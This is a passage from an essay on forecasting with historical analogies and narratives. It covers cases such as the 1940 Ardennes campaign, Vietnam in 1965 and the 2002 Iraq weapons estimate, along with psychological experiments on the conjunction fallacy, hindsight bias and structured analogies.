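Historians have since told a more complex story. Germany originally planned to attack mainly through Belgium, as the French expected. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of that plan strayed off course and came down in Belgium, which helped lead to a new plan. This one sent most of the armour through the wooded hills and narrow roads of the Ardennes, and many German generals thought it reckless. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, reportedly said he would stick with it even if it had only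 a 10 percent chance of success. Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany had no settled strategy of lightning war and took a desperate gamble.

The French then made the gamble much safer. Their commander, Maurice Gamelin, sent his best mobile forces north into Belgium and the Netherlands, including the army that had been the core of his reserve. French pilots saw long columns of vehicles in the Ardennes, but headquarters did not recognise them as the main attack. Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000) puts much of the blame on French intelligence, which had many signs of the German plan but did not put them together. German planners had studied how the French army worked and expected it to respond slowly. Chance played a part too. On 13 May, French gunners near Sedan fled after a false report of German tanks, hours before any had crossed the river Meuse.

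The technology still matters in the complex story. German aircraft bombed the defenders at Sedan for hours, and an army on foot could not have reached the coast a week after crossing the river. Tanks and aircraft were probably necessary for such a fast victory, but they were not enough to make it likely.

Later campaigns help to test the simple story. Germany used the same methods in the Soviet Union in 1941 and won huge early victories, but did not defeat the country. At Kursk in July 1943, the Soviet command knew roughly where the Germans would attack, prepared deep defences and stopped them. The defender's knowledge and reserves seem to have mattered a great deal, as the complex story implies. But these campaigns also differed from the 1940 campaign in distance, weather and the size of the armies, so they do not settle which story is right.

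Suppose that a country now equips its army with a new weapon and a forecaster must estimate the chance that it will quickly defeat an equally strong neighbour. If the simple story is right, the weapon itself makes victory likely, and the forecaster might say 70 percent. If the complex story is right, the weapon brings quick victory mainly when the attacker surprises a badly placed enemy. With invented figures, let the chance of victory be 70 percent with such a surprise and 10 percent without it, and let the chance of the surprise be 30 percent. Then

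$$P(\text{victory}) = 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

Which story a forecaster accepts also affects what evidence they should look for. If they accept the simple story, they should find out how many of the weapons the army has and how well its soldiers use them. If they accept the complex one, it is at least as important to find out where the neighbour keeps its reserves and how quickly its commanders act on a warning. News that the neighbour had moved its reserves back from the border would change a forecast based on the complex story a great deal, but would hardly affect one based on the simple story.

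Wars may call for complex narratives especially often. Kim Sterelny, whose work Farrell discusses, gives the example of a battle lost because the admiral has a stroke at the crucial moment, which no study of the two fleets would have revealed. Armies and governments give a few people great power, so one person's illness or error can change an outcome that would otherwise depend on thousands of people.

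### Chained steps and alternative routes

A forecaster can put numbers on a story by breaking it into steps. The German plan needed at least five things to go right. The Allies had to advance into Belgium. The armoured columns had to get through the Ardennes without a serious attack on them. They had to cross the Meuse before French reinforcements arrived. The French had to fail to close the gap, and the tanks had to reach the coast before the Allied armies in Belgium could escape to the south. If $S_1$ to $S_5$ are these steps, the probability that all of them happen is

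$$P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1,S_2)\cdots P(S_5 \mid S_1,\dots,S_4)$$

Suppose each of the five steps has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole plan is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so it will probably fail even though each step is likely. Small errors in the estimates also compound. At 0.9 per step the result is 0.59, and at 0.63 it is about 0.10, the chance that Halder was reportedly willing to accept.

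Adding detail therefore tends to strengthen an explanation but weaken a forecast. When historians add a well-documented event, the outcome becomes easier to understand, and Farrell's conditional probability normally rises. An event added to a forecaster's scenario may also make the outcome more probable if the whole scenario happens, but it makes the whole scenario less probable. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

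It would be just as wrong to treat 0.33 as the probability of a German victory, because there may be other ways to win. The Germans crossed the Meuse at Dinant and Monthermé as well as at Sedan. If each crossing had an independent chance of 0.5, the chance that at least one would succeed was

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.875$$

The same reasoning applies to whole stories. If an outcome can be reached by three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.33, its probability is about 0.70, more than twice that of any single route.

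Routes are seldom fully independent, though. An alert French command would have threatened all three crossings at once. If three five-step routes share a first step and are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 0.70 to about 0.64. If they always succeed or fail together, it falls to 0.33, and the extra routes add nothing. A forecaster who lists many scenarios should therefore ask what would make them all fail.

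The number of routes also depends on how broadly the forecaster describes the outcome. There were few ways for France to fall within six weeks, but more for it to lose the war eventually. In Farrell's example, a cat pushes a vase off a table just as someone bumps into the table and an earthquake shakes it. The vase would still have fallen if any one of these causes had been absent, although no single process made its fall likely.

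Sterelny similarly claims that Europe had so many sources of conflict that the First World War would have come even without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. If so, a forecaster at the start of that year could reasonably have given a high probability to war but a very low one to any particular story of how it would begin.

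## Experiments on judging and forecasting with analogies and stories

Rules for weighing analogies and stories are useful only if people can follow them. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how people use past cases and detailed accounts to make judgements. Most experiments measure how much an analogy or story changes a judgement, and only a few measure whether it makes a forecast more accurate.

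### Irrelevant resemblances

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. The basic facts were the same for everyone, but in one version refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention. These details have no bearing on whether intervention will work, so in Hesse's terms the students were responding to horizontal relations without vertical ones.

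Gilovich found a similar mistake among experienced judges in the same paper, *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. The samples were small, and the students gave advice rather than forecasts. Some of the students may have thought intervention more honourable without thinking it more likely to succeed.

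*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) tested predictions directly in four experiments with 1,282 people. In two of the experiments, some participants read that the Allies had helped cause the Second World War by treating Germany harshly at Versailles in 1919. Others read that the Allies had helped cause it by appeasing Hitler at Munich in 1938. Each participant then read a news article that described American policy in the nuclear talks with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and assigned probabilities totalling 100 percent to three things Iran might do within five years. If the lesson carried over, people who had read about Munich should have expected more trouble from a conciliatory policy, and people who had read about Versailles from an uncompromising one.

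Neither the 132 Belgian students nor the 392 British adults showed this pattern overall, though those who knew little about current affairs showed signs of it. In another experiment, 361 people read that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had either provoked the attacks of September 2001 or prevented a worse one. Those who read that the strikes had provoked the attacks expected less from Italy's campaign against the Islamic State, after adjustment for their earlier expectations. But the unadjusted averages in the paper show the opposite, so this result needs some caution. A lesson from Kosovo had no detectable effect on what 397 people expected in Catalonia.

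Across all four experiments, the correlation between the lesson and the forecast was −0.04, which could easily be chance. Among people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below average, it was −0.12, so the lesson accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in their forecasts. This effect is much weaker than Gilovich's experiment suggests. His students faced an invented crisis and had little other information, while people who follow the news already have views about Iran. Forecasters who face an unfamiliar technology are probably more like his students.

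### Detailed stories and the conjunction fallacy

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave questionnaires to 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. Poland was under martial law, and a Soviet invasion seemed possible. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations, also in 1983. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

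The longer story cannot be the more probable one, because relations end in every future in which both events happen. For any events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

The forecasters as a group broke this rule, and Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 as an example of the conjunction fallacy.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment also does not show which estimate was wrong. The story may have made one group too confident, or the other group may have guessed too low because nobody had reminded them of Poland. In the second case the scenario was useful because it described a way the outcome could happen. A forecaster who learns of such a possibility should raise the estimate for the outcome as a whole to at least the estimate for the scenario.

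People make this error less often when they estimate a number of people instead of a percentage. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though everyone in it also belongs to the first. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent did.

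### Hindsight bias

People who use a past case as an analogy usually know how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how this knowledge affects historical judgement. Students in Israel read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 percent. Students told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended in one of the remaining three ways, and each group gave the ending it had heard a probability about 15 to 17 percentage points higher than the uninformed students did.

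The students also changed their minds about which facts in the account had been important. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. Fischhoff and Beyth wrote that people generally seem unable to tell how much knowing an outcome has changed their judgement. The two psychologists asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

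Hindsight bias makes a past case look more predictable than it was, and forecasters who use that case as an analogy carry the error into their forecasts. A forecaster who recalls a 34 percent chance as 57 percent and applies it to a new case raises the odds by a factor of about 2.6 without learning anything about the new case.

Explaining a future event can have a similar effect. Lee Ross and colleagues reported in 1977 that people who had explained an event in a patient's later life thought it more likely to happen, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. Other psychologists have found the same with elections and sports. Both kinds of error are smaller after people work out how things could have gone differently, and a scenario writer can try this with little effort.

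### Persuading the public

Politicians use analogies to win support as well as to think, and the largest experiments measure persuasion. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) presented 4,444 Americans with fictional crises set in 2030. In every crisis the president chose a policy, and some respondents, chosen at random, also read that he had justified it with an analogy. One study, with 1,166 people, used a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which the president compared to Munich, and a Chinese base in Panama, which he compared to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another, with 1,809 people, used mass killings in Myanmar, which he compared to Bosnia, and a nuclear crisis with Iran, which he compared to either Vietnam or the Philippine–American War.

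On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It also raised the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points, although it contained no new information about the crisis. The largest effect was a 14.2-point rise in the share who saw the president as competent, intelligent and knowledgeable about history, so analogies may persuade people partly because the speaker seems to know some history.

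The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no significant effect. The president used them to argue against overthrowing Iran's government, which did not in itself support his actual policy of a limited strike. In a third study, 1,469 people read different justifications for defending Taiwan. The Munich analogy persuaded more people than the president's "gut" did, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of government experts' advice. The journal version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that appeals to experts work through similar mechanisms. Historical analogies may therefore be no more persuasive here than other reasonable-sounding arguments.

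Analogies had a more modest effect in a test with a real war. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky chose analogies to suit each foreign audience. He spoke of the Second World War to the British, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the Americans, and the Holocaust to Germans and Israelis. Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *Your Past is my Present*, showed people in each country excerpts from the speeches. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries but increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel.

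Menon and colleagues point out that Israelis thought their country was doing too little for Ukraine. Elsewhere, many persuadable people may already have supported aid, leaving the speeches little room to increase support. The choice of analogy alone can't explain the result, since Zelensky also invoked the Holocaust when he addressed Germany. The two projects also asked different questions, and a person can think better of a president's reasoning without wanting to send more weapons or money.

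Familiarity may also matter. Most people already had an opinion on Ukraine, but nobody had one on an invented crisis in 2030, and Ghilani and colleagues found that lessons had more effect on people who knew less. Finally, Zelensky was a foreign leader asking for help, not the audience's own president defending a decision. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance. Still, if familiarity matters a great deal, analogies will be most persuasive about new technologies, which the public and many officials know little about.

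### The structured analogies procedure

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, it relied on Milford Haven, a Welsh port that its officials considered the most comparable site. They looked no further, although Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives this as an example of how people stop searching once they have found an analogy that suits them. The paper's five-step procedure is meant to prevent this.

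1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case and, if possible, a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without considering yet how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
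5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule. In the test, the forecast was the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

One expert with more than 20 years' experience considered a hostile bid by one American telephone company for another. The expert listed three analogies: a bank takeover, rated 8, a merger of government agencies, rated 4, and a merger of facilities, rated 3. The bank takeover had succeeded at about the price first offered, so the forecast under the rule was that this bid would too. The bidder, Alltel, actually bought only the mobile business of its target, CenturyTel, which was the outcome suggested by the lowest-rated analogy.

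Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, each with three to six possible outcomes. They recruited experts by email and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised a conflict. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same figures.

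The table also includes role-play, which *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested on the same conflicts. Students act out the parts of the people in a dispute, and the decision they reach is the forecast.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% | 40% |
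| Artists' sit-in | 17% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
| Sports players' pay | 25% | 18% | 57% | 60% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% | 60% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% | 38% | 59% |
| Supermarket sales plan | 33% | 38% | 50% | 75% |
| Dispute over river water | 33% | 50% | 92% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 73% | 57% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** | **62%** |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from two, the players' pay dispute (39 points) and the water dispute (42 points). The average gain over the other six was about 5 points. Green and Armstrong report a probability of 0.04 that chance would produce a result this favourable. This is from a one-tailed test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that the procedure does harm. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

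The experts were not randomly assigned to the two methods either. Green and Armstrong counted 106 forecasts as unaided judgement, but 44 of these came from people who had tried to use structured analogies and could not think of any. The structured group therefore contained only people who could recall a similar case, and they may have understood the conflict better to begin with. However, the 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, so moving them did not make structured analogies look better.

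The most impressive result came from experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the others who used the procedure. But the 60 percent is based on 23 forecasts, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 80 percent, assuming the forecasts are independent. The reason these experts did better is also unclear. Listing several cases may have helped them find a good match, or people who can list several cases may know more. A fair test would randomly assign experts to list one analogy or several.

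After rating their analogies, the experts also made forecasts, which were 42 percent accurate. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies, the forecast was right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Counting all the analogies, or weighting them by similarity, gave an accuracy of 39 or 40 percent, slightly lower than using the closest analogy alone. This does not support the idea that pooling more cases always helps.

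### Expertise, frequencies and role-play

General expertise was a poor guide to accuracy. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared unaided experts with students on the same eight conflicts. The students were right 29 percent of the time and the experts 32 percent. Experts with less than five years' experience of conflict management were right 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those with more. People seldom get quick, clear feedback on their forecasts in such disputes, so they have little chance to learn from mistakes.

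Green and Armstrong also tried to get students to take something like the outside view. Some students chose the most likely outcome, while others imagined 100 similar situations and said how many would end in each way. Both groups were right 33 percent of the time. Asking for counts had reduced the conjunction fallacy by helping people keep their answers consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The students had no record of 100 real disputes to count, so they were only restating their guesses as frequencies. Likewise, a forecaster's "in about 5 of 100 such cases" is a base rate only if there is a list of cases behind it.

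Specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did no better. Green collected 101 forecasts from 23 of them, and 31 percent were right. Before seeing any results, 77 people from universities, business and conflict management typically expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-play to be right 40 percent of the time. Role-play was right 62 percent of the time, and was more accurate than game theorists in every conflict. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's 2003 doctoral thesis, describes 105 role-plays with 492 participants. The most common role-play result was right for seven of the eight conflicts.

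A probable reason is that each side in a dispute reacts to the other many times, and few people can follow such a sequence in their heads. Role-players act it out instead of imagining it. This addresses the problem Khosrowi raised about bed nets, where evidence was missing on how people in the target case would behave, but only if students given a page or two of description behave enough like ministers or managers. The results suggest that they often do, at least in the kinds of dispute Green chose.

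Hindsight may have made every method look somewhat better than it is in practice. Several of the conflicts had ended before the researchers wrote the descriptions. Fischhoff's students changed their view of which facts mattered once they knew an outcome, and a writer who knows the outcome could easily include the facts that point to it. Hindsight does not explain why some methods beat others, since all the forecasters worked from the same descriptions.

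### Later tests

There are few independent tests of structured analogies, and those on government policies have used a simplified version in which the experts make the final forecast themselves. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to predict the results of two policies in an EU country, a subsidy of up to €400 for students who bought laptops and a course for parents on internet safety. The experts had to forecast quantities, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a laptop, rather than pick an answer from a short list.

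The 20 experts who used analogies were 8.4 percent more accurate than the 20 who used unaided judgement. They recalled only about one analogy each, and recalling only one also gave weaker results in Green and Armstrong's test. Ten others used the Delphi method, which improved accuracy by 27 percent. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A single group of five, who recalled analogies and discussed them over an evening in a restaurant, improved on unaided judgement by 54.4 percent.

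With one group of five, luck or one well-informed member could explain the result. The Delphi group may also have had better forecasters, since its members beat the unaided group on four of the five questions before seeing any feedback. An earlier pilot of the simplified procedure, with less expert participants, found no significant advantage over unaided judgement. Taken with the original test, these results make a modest benefit likely when experts know of relevant cases, but its size is very uncertain.

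### From familiar conflicts to new technology

Managers, unions and governments have had many disputes over pay, takeovers and water, so an expert can recall similar ones and may have taken part in some. Nobody has direct experience of an unprecedented weapon, although some people have experience of the decisions that surround a new weapon, such as how a rival reacts to a threat or how an army adopts new equipment. Structured analogies are therefore better suited to forecasting those decisions than to estimating what a device can do. Role-play has a similar limit, because players can act out what two governments would do if a sensor could find submarines, but the organisers have to decide beforehand whether it can.

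The experiments also gave forecasters a list that contained the right answer. With a new technology, making the list may be the hardest part. An administrator who listed the possible uses of hobby quadcopters and left out dropping grenades would have made the right forecast impossible, however good the analogies were.

The procedure would not necessarily have corrected the British forecast of gas attacks either. Experts in 1939 would probably have rated the First World War, in which armies used gas, as the most similar case. Gas had also been used in Ethiopia and China. Unless someone had listed a war with almost no gas, such as the Spanish Civil War, every rule that Green and Armstrong tried would have produced the wrong forecast. The planners might have noticed the importance of retaliation when they listed differences between the cases, but the procedure only uses those differences to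 lower the similarity rating and has no step for judging whether one of them would block the cause.

There is a further problem with the measure of success. In Green and Armstrong's test a forecast counted as right if it picked the outcome that occurred. If a technological security shock has a 5 percent chance of occurring within ten years, a forecaster who always says "no shock" will be right 95 percent of the time and give no warning at all. For rare events it is better to score probabilities. The Brier score does this by taking the square of the difference between the forecast probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

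$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If shocks occur in 5 percent of cases, a forecaster who always says 5 percent will score 0.0475 on average, and one who always says zero will score 0.05. A study would need about 300 independent cases to have an even chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. The experiments on structured analogies used eight conflicts and two policies.

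## How governments have used precedents, and the checks historians propose

On 21 July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson met his advisers to discuss sending another 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador there, said that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war. He compared staying out to Munich in 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. These officials had detailed reports and a real decision to make, unlike the participants in most experiments on analogies. Records of such meetings show which precedents officials mentioned, but it is much harder to tell whether the precedents affected their decisions.

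### Vietnam in 1965

The most thorough attempt to show that analogies shaped officials' decisions is Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), which draws on declassified papers and interviews with a dozen of those officials. The book lists six things an analogy helps a leader do: define the situation, judge the stakes, find a policy, and estimate whether that policy will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

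The Korean War analogy could perform all six. If Vietnam was another Korea, a communist North was attacking a separate South, and the spread of communism was at stake. The remedy was to send troops, which had saved South Korea and seemed morally right as a defence against aggression. The danger was that China would join in, as it had in 1950 when American forces advanced towards its border. Munich mainly raised the stakes, since it implied that giving way would lead to a bigger war. Dien Bien Phu, the French defeat that ended France's war in Vietnam in 1954, was a warning that the Americans might lose too.

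Khong's main evidence is the kind of war Johnson chose. His options ranged from withdrawal to massive bombing and a call-up of the reserves, and he chose gradually increasing air attacks and 100,000 troops. A wish to contain communism or to keep America's promises would explain why he intervened, but not why he rejected the harsher measures his generals wanted. The Korean analogy explains both, because it gave him reason to intervene but also to avoid provoking China.

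Other explanations also fit. Johnson had domestic reasons to keep the war small, and at the July meeting he worried that it would distract the public from his economic and health programmes. Officials could also have feared China because of what they knew about it in 1965. George Ball, who opposed sending the troops, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who supported it, both mentioned that China might intervene.

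The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* also show that both sides could use the same precedent. Ball used Korea to argue against escalation and showed a chart of public support falling as casualties rose. He asked whether the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, might avoid large battles, as the communists had against the French. General Earle Wheeler replied that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that nobody knew what the Viet Cong would do when they faced 175,000 Americans.

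### Shaping a decision or justifying it

Many historians doubt that leaders learn much from the past. According to Brookings (2016), for every case in which American policymakers seem interested in learning from history, there is another in which they appear to use it to justify a policy after the fact.

A case from 1965 offers some evidence of this. On 30 June McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether the United States was in the same position as France in 1954, reproduced in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). Bundy concluded that they were not fundamentally alike, because France had been a colonial power divided over an unpopular war, while the United States was helping a people under attack and 62 percent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. The next day, according to the Presidential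 Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, Bundy advised Johnson to listen hard to Ball's case for leaving Vietnam "and then reject his proposal".

The memorandum is careful but one-sided. It compares France after seven years of war with the United States near the start of its ground war, when public support was likely to be higher. By its figures, the American side had about 1.6 soldiers for every Viet Cong fighter or activist, compared with a ratio of 1.3 for the French side. But Bundy left out North Vietnam's army of more than 300,000, which he described as remaining in the background. With that army included, the American ratio falls to about 0.65.

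Ball worried that an elusive enemy would prolong the war, casualties would rise and support at home would fall. Most of Bundy's differences between the French and American wars also did not affect this sequence. One exception may have been that Vietnamese nationalists had more reason to fight alongside Americans than under French rule, but Lodge told the July meeting that the government in Saigon had no roots in the country.

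Bundy's advice to reject Ball's proposal shows that he had made up his mind before the July meeting, but not what had persuaded him. He might have formed his view years earlier with Korea or Munich in mind. To tell whether a precedent shaped a decision or only justified it, a historian needs evidence that would be likely in one case and unlikely in the other. Public speeches are little help, because a leader who has decided for any reason will choose a persuasive precedent. Repeated private use of a precedent over several years is better evidence, which is why Khong counted private as well as public analogies. But people also try to persuade each other in private, as Lodge was doing.

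The most useful record would show what an official favoured before and after considering an analogy. Cases where officials followed an analogy to a conclusion they disliked would also help, since people who want only a justification would normally pick another precedent. Khong's evidence makes it likely that Korea influenced how Johnson fought in Vietnam, but it does not separate that influence from the effects of his domestic worries or of direct evidence about China.

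### Memorable events and missed warnings

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1976 that people learn most from events they have lived through, especially early in their careers, and from events that greatly affected their country. Such events come to mind easily whether or not they resemble the present case. Leaders who remembered how Europe had stumbled into war in 1914 were conciliatory towards Hitler, and the next generation resolved never to repeat Munich. Anthony Eden, who had judged Hitler better than most in the 1930s, was prime minister in 1956 and saw another Hitler in Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. He joined an attack on Egypt that Britain had to abandon under American pressure.

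Analogies can also lead to caution. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy worried about repeating the mistakes of 1914 and carrying out a "Pearl Harbor in reverse". According to Khong, these worries helped persuade him to choose a naval blockade over an air strike. Kennedy had learned about 1914 from a book by the historian Barbara Tuchman, but The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) notes that officials rarely have time for such study and mostly rely on experience and memory.

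These examples do not show how often analogies mislead, because historians tend to write about memorable decisions. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) similarly argues that studying only intelligence failures cannot show that a way of thinking caused them, since analysts may have thought the same way when they succeeded.

Expectations also affect how people interpret warnings. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, the many more reports that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. By late 1941 the United States was reading Japan's diplomatic messages and expected war, but a warning to the navy on 27 November named South-East Asian targets such as the Philippines and Borneo. In Hawaii the army commander feared sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that they were easier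 to guard, which made them more vulnerable to bombing. On the morning of 7 December radar operators detected the approaching Japanese aircraft, but an officer took them for American bombers due from California.

Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant information but could not pick it out from the rest. She stressed that the signals look clear only because we know what happened. For example, Japan had asked its consulate in Honolulu where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, but it also collected information about other ports.

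Officials even had a sound precedent for an attack on Pearl Harbor, but some officers misjudged the technology. In November 1940 British torpedo aircraft had crippled Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. Two months later Frank Knox, the navy secretary, warned that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Some officers thought the water there was too shallow for air-dropped torpedoes. That would have undermined the comparison with Taranto, but Japan solved the problem by fitting its torpedoes with wooden fins.

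### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies gave policymakers a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, known as a National Intelligence Estimate. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The agencies also concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no attempt since 1991 to rebuild the nuclear programme, no biological stockpile and no substantial chemical one.

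The agencies had relied heavily on Iraq's history, which they had right. Iraq had used chemical weapons, obstructed inspectors and failed to account for stocks it had declared. It had also fooled the same agencies about its nuclear program. In November 1990 they estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry, found that this discovery strongly influenced later assessments. The mistake was recent, embarrassing and the agencies' own, the kind of event that Jervis thought people learn from too readily.

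Analysts gradually came to rely on Iraq's past behaviour instead of current evidence. In 1997 a committee of nuclear analysts reported no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme, though it could not rule this out. A 1999 report to Congress, quoted in Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, acknowledged no direct evidence that Iraq had resumed weapons work but called this likely "given its past behavior". The Commission considered that inference a reasonable hypothesis, but analysts then made the mistake of requiring proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. CIA nuclear analysts later said that only a reliable and very well-placed human source could have changed their minds.

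Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes was the main evidence of a nuclear programme. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. Iraq said they were for rockets, but analysts dismissed this as a cover story. Analysts also found it suspicious that Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries. Yet sanctions also banned Iraq from importing such tubes for conventional weapons, so it would have hidden the purchase either way.

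Analysts also treated unsuccessful searches as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. Under the odds rule, a failed search cannot by itself make a hidden programme more likely. Suppose that Iraq's history justifies a 60 percent probability of a programme, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and that Iraq hides things so well that a search would miss a real programme 90 percent of the time. If there is no programme, the search is certain to find nothing, so a failure multiplies the odds by

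$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{programme})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{no programme})} = \frac{0.9}{1} = 0.9$$

One failed search lowers the probability that a programme exists only to about 57 percent, but ten independent failures would lower it to about 34 percent. The fall would be smaller if the same trick hid the programme from every search. It would have been reasonable for analysts to give these failures little weight, but not to treat them as evidence that a programme existed.

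The estimate also based uncertain judgements on other uncertain judgements. Almost all the information about mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical programme until Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Analysts also saw more activity at suspected chemical sites in satellite images, but did not realise how many more images the satellites were now taking.

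History alone does not explain the estimate, because analysts knew the same history in 1999 and were more cautious. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that policymakers' views began to influence the agencies in 2002. The Commission found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts denied it, though people do not always notice what influences them. Jervis also rejects it as the main cause. He points instead to Curveball and to a CIA analyst who decided early that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agencies therefore did use new evidence, but their view of Iraq's past made them too ready to believe it.

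Jervis thinks better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without changing their conclusion. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks but wanted Iran to believe he might still have them, while hoping to persuade the United Nations to lift sanctions. Few analysts would have found this policy plausible in advance. Jervis therefore blames them less for relying on Iraq's past than for not seeing how much they relied on it and not telling policymakers.

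### Neustadt and May's checks

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May proposed a set of checks for officials. According to War on the Rocks, the checks are meant to slow the "plunge toward action" that often follows when a crisis reminds someone of an earlier one. NASA includes the basic steps in its guide to using history, and they are simple enough to work through in a short meeting.

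1. List what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people presume.
2. When someone offers an analogy, list how the past case is like the present one and how it differs.
3. Trace the history of the issue from its beginning, noting when it changed and why. Neustadt and May advised officials to ask "What's the story?" before asking what the problem is.

They also recommended asking what new facts would change a decision. In their example, from 1976, American officials feared that a new swine flu would resemble the 1918 pandemic. A medical adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would justify stopping a national vaccination campaign before it began, but nobody gave a serious answer. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came.

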